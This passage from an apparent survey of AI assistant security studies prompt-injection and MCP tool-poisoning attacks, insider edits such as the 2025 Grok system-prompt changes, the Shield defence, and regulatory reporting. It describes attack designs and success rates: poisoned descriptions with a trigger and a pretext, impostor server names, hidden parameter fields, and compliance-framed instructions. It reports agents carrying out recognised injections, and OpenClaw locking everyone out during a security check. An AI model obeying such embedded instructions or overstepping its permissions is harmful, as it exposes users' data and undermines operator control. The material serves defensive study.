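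An appendix reports further results for a medical assistant on 500 queries. On GPT-4, the outsider's two attacks and the insider's all reached 100 per cent. On GPT-3.5, the outsider's attacks reached 71 and 93 per cent and the insider's reached 96. The researchers also repeated the shopping test with settings that make a model's answers more varied. The gap on GPT-3.5 then shrank. With GPT-3.5 also acting as the judge, the outsider reached between 88 and 96 per cent and the insider between 98 and 99. The evidence for a stronger insider therefore comes mainly from the weaker model. The researchers did not test an outsider on biased advice, invented reviews or requests for personal details, so the two cannot be compared on those goals.

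The two attackers also had different tasks. The outsider used text to tell the model to repeat a particular insult, while the insider told the model to be as rude as possible in its own words. Both outputs count as toxic content, but one may be easier to obtain than the other.

The experiment understates what an insider can do. Someone who controls β could replace the answer with any text, without the model's cooperation. In the test, the insider instead asked the model to rewrite its answer, and succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. An insider can also do things that an attacker who only writes text can't, such as copying every customer's query as it arrives.

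It also overstates what an outsider can do, because the outsider started with malicious text already in the database record that the application was going to retrieve. A real outsider has to get the text there first. The chance of a successful attack is the chance of doing that multiplied by the success rate once the text is in place, and Jiang and colleagues measured only the success rate. If only the shop's staff can edit product records, an outsider has to break in, but if the assistant also reads customer reviews, an outsider can post the text in a review, as can a very large number of other people.

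An insider can do a wider range of harm than an outsider, and can often go unnoticed for longer. But if the system reads text that the public can write, an outsider may succeed just as often at causing any single harm that the model can produce on instruction.

### What a signature can establish

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence called Shield, a program that sits in front of the model on the provider's side. It relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key can compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder signed the message and that nobody has changed a word of it since.

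The user's software signs the query together with a session number. The application builds P_A as usual and sends it to Shield with the signed query. Shield checks the signature to confirm that the application has not altered P_U, then uses the model to check both texts for anything harmful the application has added. Shield forwards P_A and returns the answer if the model finds nothing, but forwards only the user's query if the model reports an attack. The application then submits its edited answer, which the model compares with the original. Shield signs whichever version it accepts, and the user's software checks that signature.

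With GPT-4 as the judge, Shield caught at least 99 per cent of the bias and toxicity attacks and 80 per cent of the attempts to add invented reviews. The application still answered every query when there was no attack. GPT-3.5 was a weaker judge and missed 29 per cent of the rewritten answers.

The researchers prove that an application cannot forge the user's query or Shield's reply if the underlying signature scheme is secure. They also state that a defence with these two properties provably deals with both insiders and outsiders. The proof does not support that claim, because a signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the message is true or harmless.

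A valid signature does not stop the outsider's attack. The user signs a genuine query and an honest application forwards it unaltered, yet the model still receives an insult from the database. Signing the database records would not help if the attacker had submitted the text through an ordinary review form, because the shop's system would sign it along with everyone else's. Shield also cannot reject every P_A that differs from P_U, because applications are meant to add information to queries.

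A language model therefore judges the content, and it reads the attacker's words as it does so. Shield gives the model different instructions for bias, toxicity, invented reviews and requests for personal data, so an operator has to know in advance which harms to look for. The model might also judge a shop to be biased for telling its assistant to mention this week's offer. The scheme also requires the user's key to be in software that the application's developer does not control, because a dishonest shop that supplied this software could sign any query it liked.

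### What staff can change

The most effective method in Jiang and colleagues' results was adding a sentence to the system prompt. Some employees at the company that runs an assistant can make that kind of change as part of their normal work. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define the insider or operator by privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings, each of which gives a different kind of power.

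An edit to the system prompt affects every conversation at once. Because the prompt is ordinary text, a company may let people edit it even if it would never let them change the program's code.

The retrieval store is the collection of documents that an assistant searches for answers. Anyone who can add a document to it has the same power as the outsider in the experiment, without having to break in. If a company's assistant searches a shared drive, nearly every employee may have this power. These employees are insiders to the company, but most of them can influence the assistant only through the text it reads.

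Tool settings determine which add-ons the assistant loads, where it can send data, and which actions need a user's confirmation. Removing a confirmation step does not change the assistant's answers, so users may not notice until the assistant does something they would have refused.

Logs record what users typed and what the assistant did. An employee who can read them can steal confidential data without touching the model, and one who can edit them can hide other changes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list abuse of logging among the typical insider attacks, along with blocking colleagues from rolling back to an earlier version.

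Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. Someone who can alter the weights could change the model's behaviour in ways that inspecting the prompt would not reveal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes theft of the weights from misuse inside the company, because a stolen copy is entirely outside the developer's control. Whoever holds it can remove the safety training and run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

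Most companies that build assistants rent a model from a provider and never hold its weights, but their staff can still change everything else on the list.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In 2025 xAI twice attributed Grok's behaviour to changes the company had not approved.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee...*). The company reversed it after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. According to eWeek, he also said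 that code reviewers had missed the change.

The second change had more visible effects. Early on 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics...* (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a reply about attacks on white farmers. Grok made nearly identical points each time. Golbeck inferred that somebody had written the response into the system and that it was appearing far more often than intended.

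xAI published its explanation nearly two days after the change. The company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, describes an unauthorised modification to the prompt of Grok's reply bot. The modification told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

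The Associated Press attributed the change to an employee. In describing the incident, xAI's statement did not identify who was responsible, although the checks on employees it promised also suggest it was an employee. VentureBeat noted that xAI had given no names or technical detail. One user received a reply from Grok that a "rogue employee" had made the change, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence of who edited its prompt. The public therefore knows what kind of access the person used, but not the motive. An analyst can still work out which controls would have prevented the change.

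Two incidents in July had other causes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'...* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to its own code had unexpectedly brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. A week later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that answer. The people who spread the meme had no access to xAI's systems and may not have been trying to influence Grok at all.

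All these explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in how they were received. If they are accurate, a well-meaning employee, an unknown person who evaded review, a faulty update and strangers on the internet each caused the same chatbot to misbehave within six months. A user who saw an offensive reply would have had little chance of telling which was responsible.

### Review, separation of duties and audit logs

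Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties, approval workflows, access control, audit logs and careful key management as defences against insiders. Their survey only lists these controls, which are all older than language models. The Grok incidents give some idea of where these controls fail.

Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. For a system prompt, one employee writes the change and another has to approve it before release. The February change is a reminder that the second person may approve something without studying it. Prompts are also harder to review than they look, because a reviewer can't reliably predict how a sentence will affect a model's answers. Reviewers could check a change more thoroughly by running the same questions through the old and new prompts and comparing the results. If somebody had done this in May with a few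 dozen everyday questions, they would very probably have found the fault, since Grok was bringing up South Africa in replies about baseball and video games.

Careful review doesn't help if people can skip it. In May, xAI had a policy that prompt changes needed review, but evidently no mechanism that always enforced it. A company can build the rule into its release system, so that the servers load only versions with a second person's recorded approval. A dishonest employee would then have to recruit a colleague or tamper with the release system. The system's administrators could still bypass it, but they are usually a much smaller group.

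The July code update exposed a different weakness. A reviewer who read only the stored system prompt might have missed the old instructions, because they came from elsewhere in the program. In Jiang and colleagues' notation, the company needs to inspect P_A, the complete text that reaches the model, because any part of α can add to it.

An audit log records who changed what and when. It helps a company find and reverse a change, though it does not prevent one, and it may deter people who know it exists. The people whose actions it records must not be able to edit it, so companies often have a separate team control it. Logs matter most when the harm is hard to see. Users noticed Grok's behaviour in May within hours, but a slight preference for one brand of coffee, like the bias in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, might go unnoticed for months because no single answer looks wrong. The record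 of the edit could then be the only clear evidence.

Publishing the prompt lets users help review it, as they did in February. This works only if the system is running the published prompt, and it doesn't let users check tool settings, retrieved documents or weights. Outsiders can also read the prompt and may find instructions to exploit.

Having a second person approve changes takes time, and a company sometimes has to correct a harmful prompt in minutes. For emergencies, it can let one person make a change that expires unless a colleague approves it later. A very small team may have no suitable second reviewer. More detailed conversation logs also give an insider more private data to steal, so access to the logs should also be limited.

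### Reporting insider risk to regulators

xAI chose what to disclose about its two unauthorised changes. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, propose regular reports to regulators on the risks from models that AI developers use internally. Their concern is with employees or contractors who might steal such a model, sabotage it, or use it for something catastrophic such as developing a biological weapon.

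They organise the evidence on insiders under means, motive and opportunity. For means, a developer would report how much more its internal models help a would-be attacker than public models do. For motive, it would describe its background checks, violations of security rules, and how it handles staff whose behaviour causes concern. For opportunity, it would state roughly how many people can use the model, retrain it or reach its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. It would also say whether it logs all use and which operations more than one person must authorise.

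Such numbers are useful to a regulator because a developer can count the people with access to its weights, even though nobody can count how many of them have bad intentions. If the number doubles between reports, the regulator can ask why. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting the material on insiders in a confidential annex, because a description of the controls could help someone evade them.

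Existing rules demand much less detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for protection against insider threats, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

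The proposal would not have covered what happened to Grok, because it concerns internal use and Grok was answering the public. Even for an internal model, Delaney and colleagues class an updated system prompt or a single new tool as a minor change that does not by itself require a new assessment. This is reasonable for reports about catastrophic harm, which would otherwise have to be redone constantly, but it means the reports would leave out the most common ways for staff to alter an assistant.

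Present defences may not stop some insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote a risk report from February 2026 in which Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its security standard, because defending against them would need more investment than it had yet made. They also say that reports are no substitute for safeguards and are useful only to the extent that regulators can assess them.

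### An AI agent as an insider

Delaney and colleagues apply means, motive and opportunity to AI models as well as to staff. The European code's clause on insider threats also covers sabotage by models and attempts by a model to copy itself out of the company. An agent fits this section's definition of an insider because it is a component with legitimate access.

The comparison works best for opportunity. Ingrid's assistant can read her mailbox and send mail in her name, as a human assistant with her password could. A company can ask the same questions about an agent as about a new employee: which systems it can reach, which actions need approval, and who checks the record afterwards. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether their models can run commands, whether the code they write is used without human review, and whether they can increase their own permissions.

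Motive is more difficult, because employees may act out of grievance, ideology or loyalty to a foreign state, and whether a language model has anything comparable is disputed. Delaney and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by asking whether the model is inclined to cause harm, which is a question about behaviour. Their evidence would include tests that give a model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave, records of models cheating on tasks, and analysis of a model's internal workings. They acknowledge that models sometimes only appear to share their developers' aims, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

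They also exclude failures in which a model lacks the ability to do a task correctly. An analyst of add-ons cannot exclude unintended harm so easily. Deng and colleagues show that harm can occur without an attacker. When asked for a security inspection, OpenClaw changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. The closest human parallel is the xAI employee who changed a prompt in February because it seemed helpful.

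Deterrence hardly carries over from employees to models. Employees know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and Delaney and colleagues count strong deterrence as part of the case that a company's staff are safe, but they include nothing equivalent for models. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose, so a developer who wants it to behave differently has to retrain or restrict it.

Models are in some ways easier to vet than job applicants, because a company can run thousands of tests on an exact copy and repeat them whenever the model changes. But the results are less dependable, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it has just read. One sentence in a calendar invitation is unlikely to turn an employee who has passed a background check against the company, but it may turn an agent, giving an outsider the use of an insider's credentials. Testing cannot rule this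 out, because nobody can try every text the model might encounter.

The analogy with employees can also make a company too lenient with an agent. The company can, for instance, record an agent's every action and withdraw all its permissions between tasks, which few employees would accept. Delaney and colleagues note that employment and privacy laws limit what a developer may report about its staff.

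Separation of duties needs care when agents replace people. A second employee is a useful check because they have different knowledge and an attacker would have to deceive or recruit them separately. If one agent proposes a payment and a second copy of the same model approves it after reading the same email, an instruction that misleads the first copy may well mislead the second.

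## The attack surface an add-on creates

An installed add-on has insider access and also gives other people new ways to reach the model. A system's attack surface is the set of points through which an attacker can put data in, take data out or cause actions. Ingrid's calendar plugin added several such points to her assistant. Its developer and anyone who sends her an invitation can now write text that the model reads.

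A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker use a point on the attack surface in a way the designer did not intend. A form on a public website is part of the site's attack surface even if the code behind it has no flaws. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, so a serious flaw poses little risk if no attacker can reach it.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an ordinary vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that connects host applications to remote MCP servers. During login, a malicious server could supply a specially written address that made the program run commands on the user's computer. Developers can fix this kind of error by checking the address. Tool poisoning has no equivalent fix, because the host application has to show tool descriptions to the model. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats injection and poisoning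 separately from catalogued software flaws, although it attributes both to insufficient checks on data that passes through tool interfaces.

Software makers also disagree with researchers about what counts as a vulnerability. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes five problems in the handling of data from MCP servers. Four organisations received reports of these problems and rejected all five. LangChain, which makes a popular library for building agents, replied to one report that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. They are trusted by Anderson's definition, but that means users are exposed if a server turns out to be malicious.

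Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, separate surface from risk with a formula:

ResidualRisk = Exposure × (1 − ControlCoverage)

Hao and Tan measure a server's exposure as a weighted count of its sensitive features, such as reading private data or sending it out. Control coverage is the share of that exposure with safeguards, and residual risk is the exposure that remains without them. One email server had an exposure of 14 and coverage of 0.25, which left a residual risk of 10.5. Added safeguards raised coverage to 0.70 and cut residual risk to 4.2, while exposure stayed at 14 because the server could still read and send mail. Hao and Tan chose the weights by hand, and their formula doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, so the scores are better suited to comparing designs than to estimating expected harm.

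### Names and descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies three parts of an effective poisoned description: a condition that triggers the harmful action, the action itself and a plausible reason for it. For example, an add-on might offer a "security check" and state in its description that the model must read the user's private key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the model reads the key with an ordinary file tool from another add-on. The model never calls the poisoned tool, so a user who reviews the calls sees only trusted tools.

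The trigger condition matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues took malicious texts from InjecAgent, an earlier test of instructions hidden in tools' replies, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode on, these texts succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for malicious texts written specifically as tool descriptions. The InjecAgent texts contained an instruction but didn't specify when to follow it. Such an instruction works better in a reply, which arrives while the model is deciding what to do next, than in a description, which the model reads before the user has asked for anything. A model's resistance to attacks through one surface is therefore weak evidence that it will resist attacks through another.

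An attacker can also imitate a tool the user already trusts. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious server named "official-paypal-server" alongside PayPal's real "paypal-mcp-server". The model can judge the servers only by their names and descriptions, and may choose the impostor because of the word "official". The impostor's description need not contain instructions, so a reviewer looking for suspicious commands could miss it. Exaggerated praise for a tool can have a similar effect, and an ordinary company may use it to win business.

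If two tools have exactly the same name, the outcome depends on the software that registers them. Some libraries fail or drop one of the definitions. Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, rejects the duplicate. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, this rule blocked all 14 attacks that reused a trusted tool's name, even though it doesn't inspect tool descriptions.

### Parameters

A developer can collect data through a tool's parameters, which are the fields the model fills in when it calls the tool. For example, the developer of a restaurant-booking tool could add a field for health details on the pretext of preventing allergic reactions. If the user mentioned an illness earlier in the conversation, the model may include it.

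In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for adding two numbers that had an extra text field. Its description contained instructions for the model to fill the field with the contents of two private files and not to tell the user. Asking the user to approve the call gives limited protection. In Claude Desktop and Cline, an extension for Visual Studio Code, users had to scroll sideways in the approval dialog to see the full values, so stolen text could be out of view.

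A poisoned description can also change the parameters the model passes to another add-on's tool. For instance, an attacker might write in the description that all outgoing mail must go through a certain address for security logging. The model then calls the correct mail tool with the wrong recipient. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this design had an average success rate of 46.7 per cent, compared with 36.7 and 26.7 per cent for the two designs that made the model call an unrelated tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed recipient is harder for a model to detect because the call itself is the one the user wanted.

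### Bundled code

An attacker who supplies code does not have to manipulate the model. When a host application starts a local MCP server, the server's startup code runs on the user's computer before the user types a request. Code inside a tool runs when the model calls the tool for its advertised purpose. What that code does is not normally visible to the model or the host application.

Installation instructions are also part of the attack surface. Users often copy a launch command from the developer's web page, and the command may grant far more access than the server needs. Zhao and colleagues describe a command that runs a server inside a container, which is meant to isolate it, but also gives the container access to the computer's entire disk. Most host applications start every registered server each time they open, including any malicious ones.

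A dishonest developer of a remote server has a strong reason to use tool poisoning, because the server's code cannot open the user's files and the model may be the only way to reach them. An unrestricted local server's code can open those files directly, so its developer does not need to go through the model.

### Replies

Replies can carry injected instructions too. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a malicious memo tool saves the user's memo, then returns a reply telling the model to email it to an outside address. A legitimate add-on can also pass on instructions written by a third party, as with the hotel listing. Reading the add-on's description would not reveal either attack, and a malicious developer can tailor the reply to what the model has just sent.

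Replies and attachments may contain images as well as text. Hao and Tan put an attacker's chosen destination only in an image, which the application converted to text. In all five runs, the model sent a message to that destination. When they repeated the test with a hardened server, the application still read the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attacker's destination.

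### Stored state

Some add-ons save notes, memories or logs, which, like Ingrid's notes folder, can carry an injected instruction into later conversations. Even if an add-on has no permanent storage, its replies usually stay in the context for the rest of the conversation.

An attacker can also use storage to collect data. Huang and colleagues tested a tool described as having priority over all others. In the code editor Cursor, the model followed this description and called the tool before any other, so the tool logged the user's requests and tool use without the user's knowledge.

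In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks on stored memory succeeded 118 times out of 1,025 (11.5 per cent), compared with 27.2 per cent for poisoned descriptions. Each test consisted of a single user request, so the 11.5 per cent rate is poor evidence about instructions that take effect days later.

### Add-ons that share a context

Because add-ons shared one context, the AMZPRO add-on changed the language of ChatGPT's answers although the model never called it, and Expedia's description drew travel questions away from rival add-ons. A hostile developer can go further and write a description that instructs the model to call the developer's tool after every other tool and pass it the results for a supposed security check, so that one add-on could collect data from all the others.

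With n add-ons in a context, each can influence the other n − 1, which gives n(n − 1) directed pairs. The pairs are directed because a calendar plugin's influence on a mail tool is separate from the mail tool's influence on the calendar plugin. Three add-ons give 6 pairs, ten give 90, and adding an eleventh creates 20 more. A company that only reviews ten add-ons separately has not examined any of the 90 pairs.

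Most pairs need little attention, because an attack through a pair requires one add-on whose text an attacker can influence and another that can do something the attacker wants. Users can reduce the number of pairs by loading fewer add-ons at a time. Splitting ten add-ons evenly between two conversations gives 40 pairs instead of 90, provided that neither conversation reads what the other has saved.

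### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some dangerous combinations involve more than two abilities. Willison warns against combining three in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this the "lethal trifecta" because an attacker who controls the untrusted content may be able to make the agent send them the private data.

Suppose a recruiter installs an add-on that reads candidates' files, another that opens web pages and a third that sends text messages. All three come from honest developers and work as described. One candidate's website contains an instruction for AI assistants to text the other candidates' files to a certain number. When the recruiter asks for a summary of the website, the instruction enters the model's context. If the model obeys, it reads the files with the first add-on and sends them with the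 third.

A reviewer who examined any one of these add-ons alone would have found nothing wrong. The first has no contact with strangers, the web add-on has no private data, and the messaging add-on has nothing secret to send. Removing any one of the three abilities would stop this theft, even if the model still obeyed the instruction.

An assistant's ability to send data out is easy to overlook. Opening a web page sends its address to the site's server, and that address can contain stolen text, as it did in EchoLeak. The recruiter's web add-on could therefore supply both the untrusted content and a way to send data out, without the messaging add-on. Ingrid's assistant already has all three abilities through her mail account, before she installs any add-ons.

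Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case involving GitHub, where developers store code in public and private repositories. A developer's AI assistant read a malicious file in a public repository, which led it to use a second tool to send out data from private ones.

The combination is a test only for data theft. An injected instruction to delete files or cancel appointments can cause harm without access to private data or a way to send data out.

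### Success rates on different surfaces

Zhao and colleagues tested the widest range of surfaces. They built 12 malicious servers, one for each kind of attack they identified, and installed them locally. The main tests used ten pairings of a host application with a model. The host applications were Claude Desktop, Cursor and one built with the fast-agent library, and the models were leading ones from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. They ran each attack 15 times per pairing, each time in a new conversation.

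Six kinds of attack succeeded every time in every pairing where the researchers tried them. Four worked by running bundled code, one by using a dangerous launch command that the host applications accepted without checking, and one by putting malicious content in a tool's reply. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time on average.

In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 17 attacks against three platforms, again 15 times each. Seven of the attacks came from malicious servers. The table gives the success rates for five of them and the average for all seven.

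| Attack by a malicious server | Claude Desktop (Claude Opus 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | Cursor (default settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of a tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of a server's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interference with another tool ("shadowing") | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Instruction in retrieved content | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
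| Average of all seven attacks | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |

Client-side attacks, such as prompt injection typed into the conversation, had an average success rate of 33.3 per cent on Claude Desktop and 80 per cent on Cursor. Two attacks on the network connection succeeded every time, but they require an attacker who can already intercept or redirect traffic.

Instructions in retrieved content succeeded much less often here than malicious replies did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The attacks' different goals may explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to models passing malicious content on to users, which a model can do without obeying any instruction.

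A success rate of 100 per cent in Yang and colleagues' table means that one version of an attack worked in all 15 trials. That result is good evidence that the attack is reliable, but not that most poisoned descriptions would work. Shaikh and Montaruli used 45 attack scenarios and found a success rate of 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model in the same family as the one on Claude Desktop.

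### The host application's influence

The same model can behave differently in different host applications. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o obeyed the poisoned description every time in the fast-agent application and never in Cursor. When they gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent. The prompt did little to protect the other models they tested in Cursor, which still obeyed the description in at least 93 per cent of trials.

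In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested seven host applications against four poisoned tools, designed to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script. They rated 16 of the 28 pairings safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Cursor was unsafe against all four attacks. Cline was unsafe only against the script, and it recognised the attempt to read private files and warned the user.

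Some of the protection came from the application's interface. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the deceptive link could not be created. In other cases the model refused. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their comparison can't establish this. Most applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor chose among several models by default, so its poor results may be partly due to the models.

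Shaikh and Montaruli came to the opposite conclusion from a larger experiment in July 2026. They tested 18 models in 12 set-ups, 11 using libraries for building agents and one connecting directly to the model. With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a usable result. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of these, or 22.9 per cent. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, while the rates for individual models ranged from 0.4 to 49.7 per cent. None of the set-ups deliberately checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions.

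Looking at what each study varied helps reconcile their results. A library passes descriptions to the model and adds little else, while a finished application has its own system prompt, approval dialogs and display. Even across the nine similar set-ups, the rate for a single model typically varied by about 10 percentage points, and by 36.5 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Shaikh and Montaruli found that the choice of model had a larger effect than the set-up, but they did not test finished applications.

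### Hardened servers

A careless developer can make a benign add-on easier to exploit. Hao and Tan built deliberately insecure servers for handling email, documents and cryptocurrency. Across four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, attacks succeeded in 31.9 per cent of 2,579 completed runs. The rate was 22.6 per cent for tool poisoning, 34.5 per cent for malicious servers added alongside the others and 38.7 per cent for instructions in images. Attacks that combined several steps succeeded less often than simpler ones (27.3 against 36.5 per cent), probably because more could go wrong.

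They then hardened each server with checks on sensitive inputs, lists of permitted destinations, plainer descriptions and better logs. The changes averaged 27 lines of code per server and reduced the number of warnings from an automatic code check from 29 to zero. In separate tests of 36 runs per workflow, the success rate fell from 33.3 per cent to zero for email and from 75 to 50 per cent for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3 to 25 per cent for documents.

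With so few runs, the rise for documents may be partly chance. It is still a reason not to rely on the residual risk formula, under which the document server's score improved greatly, from 15.75 to 5.40. Hao and Tan attribute the discrepancy to changes in the agent's behaviour that checking the code does not capture.

### Whether more capable models are more susceptible

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often easier to attack through tool descriptions because they are better at following instructions. They added poisoned tools to 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, creating 1,348 test cases, although their breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. They ran the cases on 20 model settings, all from 2025 or earlier. The attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 per cent. Models seldom recognised the attack.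 Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3 per cent of cases.

The paper's best evidence comes from Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Turning it on raised the success rate at every size, for example from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent in the smallest model. Size had a less regular effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8, 27.1, 58.5 and 50.6 per cent.

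Newer results, such as the rates from Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests, do not support a general rule that greater capability makes models more susceptible.

| Model | Successful attacks / usable tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
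| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was about twice as susceptible as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think this is probably because the companies differ in how much they have trained their models to resist such attacks. They also note that their scenarios come from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks and could do worse against new ones. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but carried it out anyway.

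DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 3.6 per cent in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests and 70.9 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues recorded only the model's first choice of tool call, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli ran the agent through the whole task. A model that often fails at long tasks may also fail to complete an attack. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model performed its tasks when it was not under attack, so we cannot distinguish this kind of failure from real resistance in their results.

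Training also helps more against some attacks than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks through WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents, on two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Two attacks that relied only on a malicious tool being present succeeded every time on the older models, and 94 and 100 per cent of the time on the newer ones. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description were mostly less effective on the newer models, with one's success rate falling from 74 to 59 per cent and another's from 35 to 17. A model can learn to reject suspicious instructions, but it has little reason to reject a tool that appears to do what the user wants.

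### What the success rates measure

The studies count success differently, so their headline rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | What counts as a successful attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model requests a call to a legitimate tool that would do the harm | 36.5% of valid responses |
| Zhao and colleagues | The attack has its intended effect and nothing blocks it | 89.3% for poisoned descriptions |
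| Yang and colleagues | Any breach of the researchers' specification for secure use of MCP | 75–78% for malicious servers |
| Huang and colleagues | The attack finishes without detection | 5 of 28 pairings, with 7 more partly safe |
| Hao and Tan | Records show protected data reaching the attacker or an unauthorised action | 31.9% of completed runs |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent makes a call that serves the attack, or the attacker's server receives a request | 22.9% of usable tests |

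*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that a fully reproducible evaluation of MCP agents may still report an outcome that its own labels partly define. For example, Yang and colleagues' specification allows only verified tools to run, so running an impostor tool would be a breach even if the tool did nothing harmful.

Shaikh and Montaruli graded the evidence for each success. The planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 255 tests, which is 12.1 per cent of the successes and 2.8 per cent of all usable tests. The real risk is probably higher than 2.8 per cent, because in 1,067 other successes the model called the attacker's own tool, which the researchers had built only to record the call. A real attacker's tool could have kept whatever the call contained.

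A repeat of the whole experiment gave the same result for 93.5 per cent of the combinations, so an attacker gains little by retrying a failed attack. But an attacker can choose the version that works best. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66 per cent of the time, almost three times the overall rate.

Every test in this section began with the hostile or careless add-on already installed, so the success rates don't include the chance that a user installs one. If one user in a thousand installed a hostile add-on whose attack succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time, about 2 users in 10,000 would be affected. If the attack depended on tool poisoning, switching from the most susceptible model to the most resistant could reduce that number more than a hundredfold. Switching would make no difference if the add-on was an unrestricted local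 server with malicious startup code, because that code runs whichever model the user chooses.

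## Authority: what an add-on or agent is allowed to do

A hostile or hijacked add-on can often do more harm than its permissions suggest. A permission is a rule that lets a program perform a certain action on a certain object, such as reading a mailbox. Authority is everything the program can cause to happen, directly or through others. Suppose an add-on has permission only to read Ingrid's email. Many online shops email a password-reset link to customers who forget their password. The add-on's developer could request a link for Ingrid's account, read it through the add-on and take over the account, even though the shop never gave the add-on any permission.

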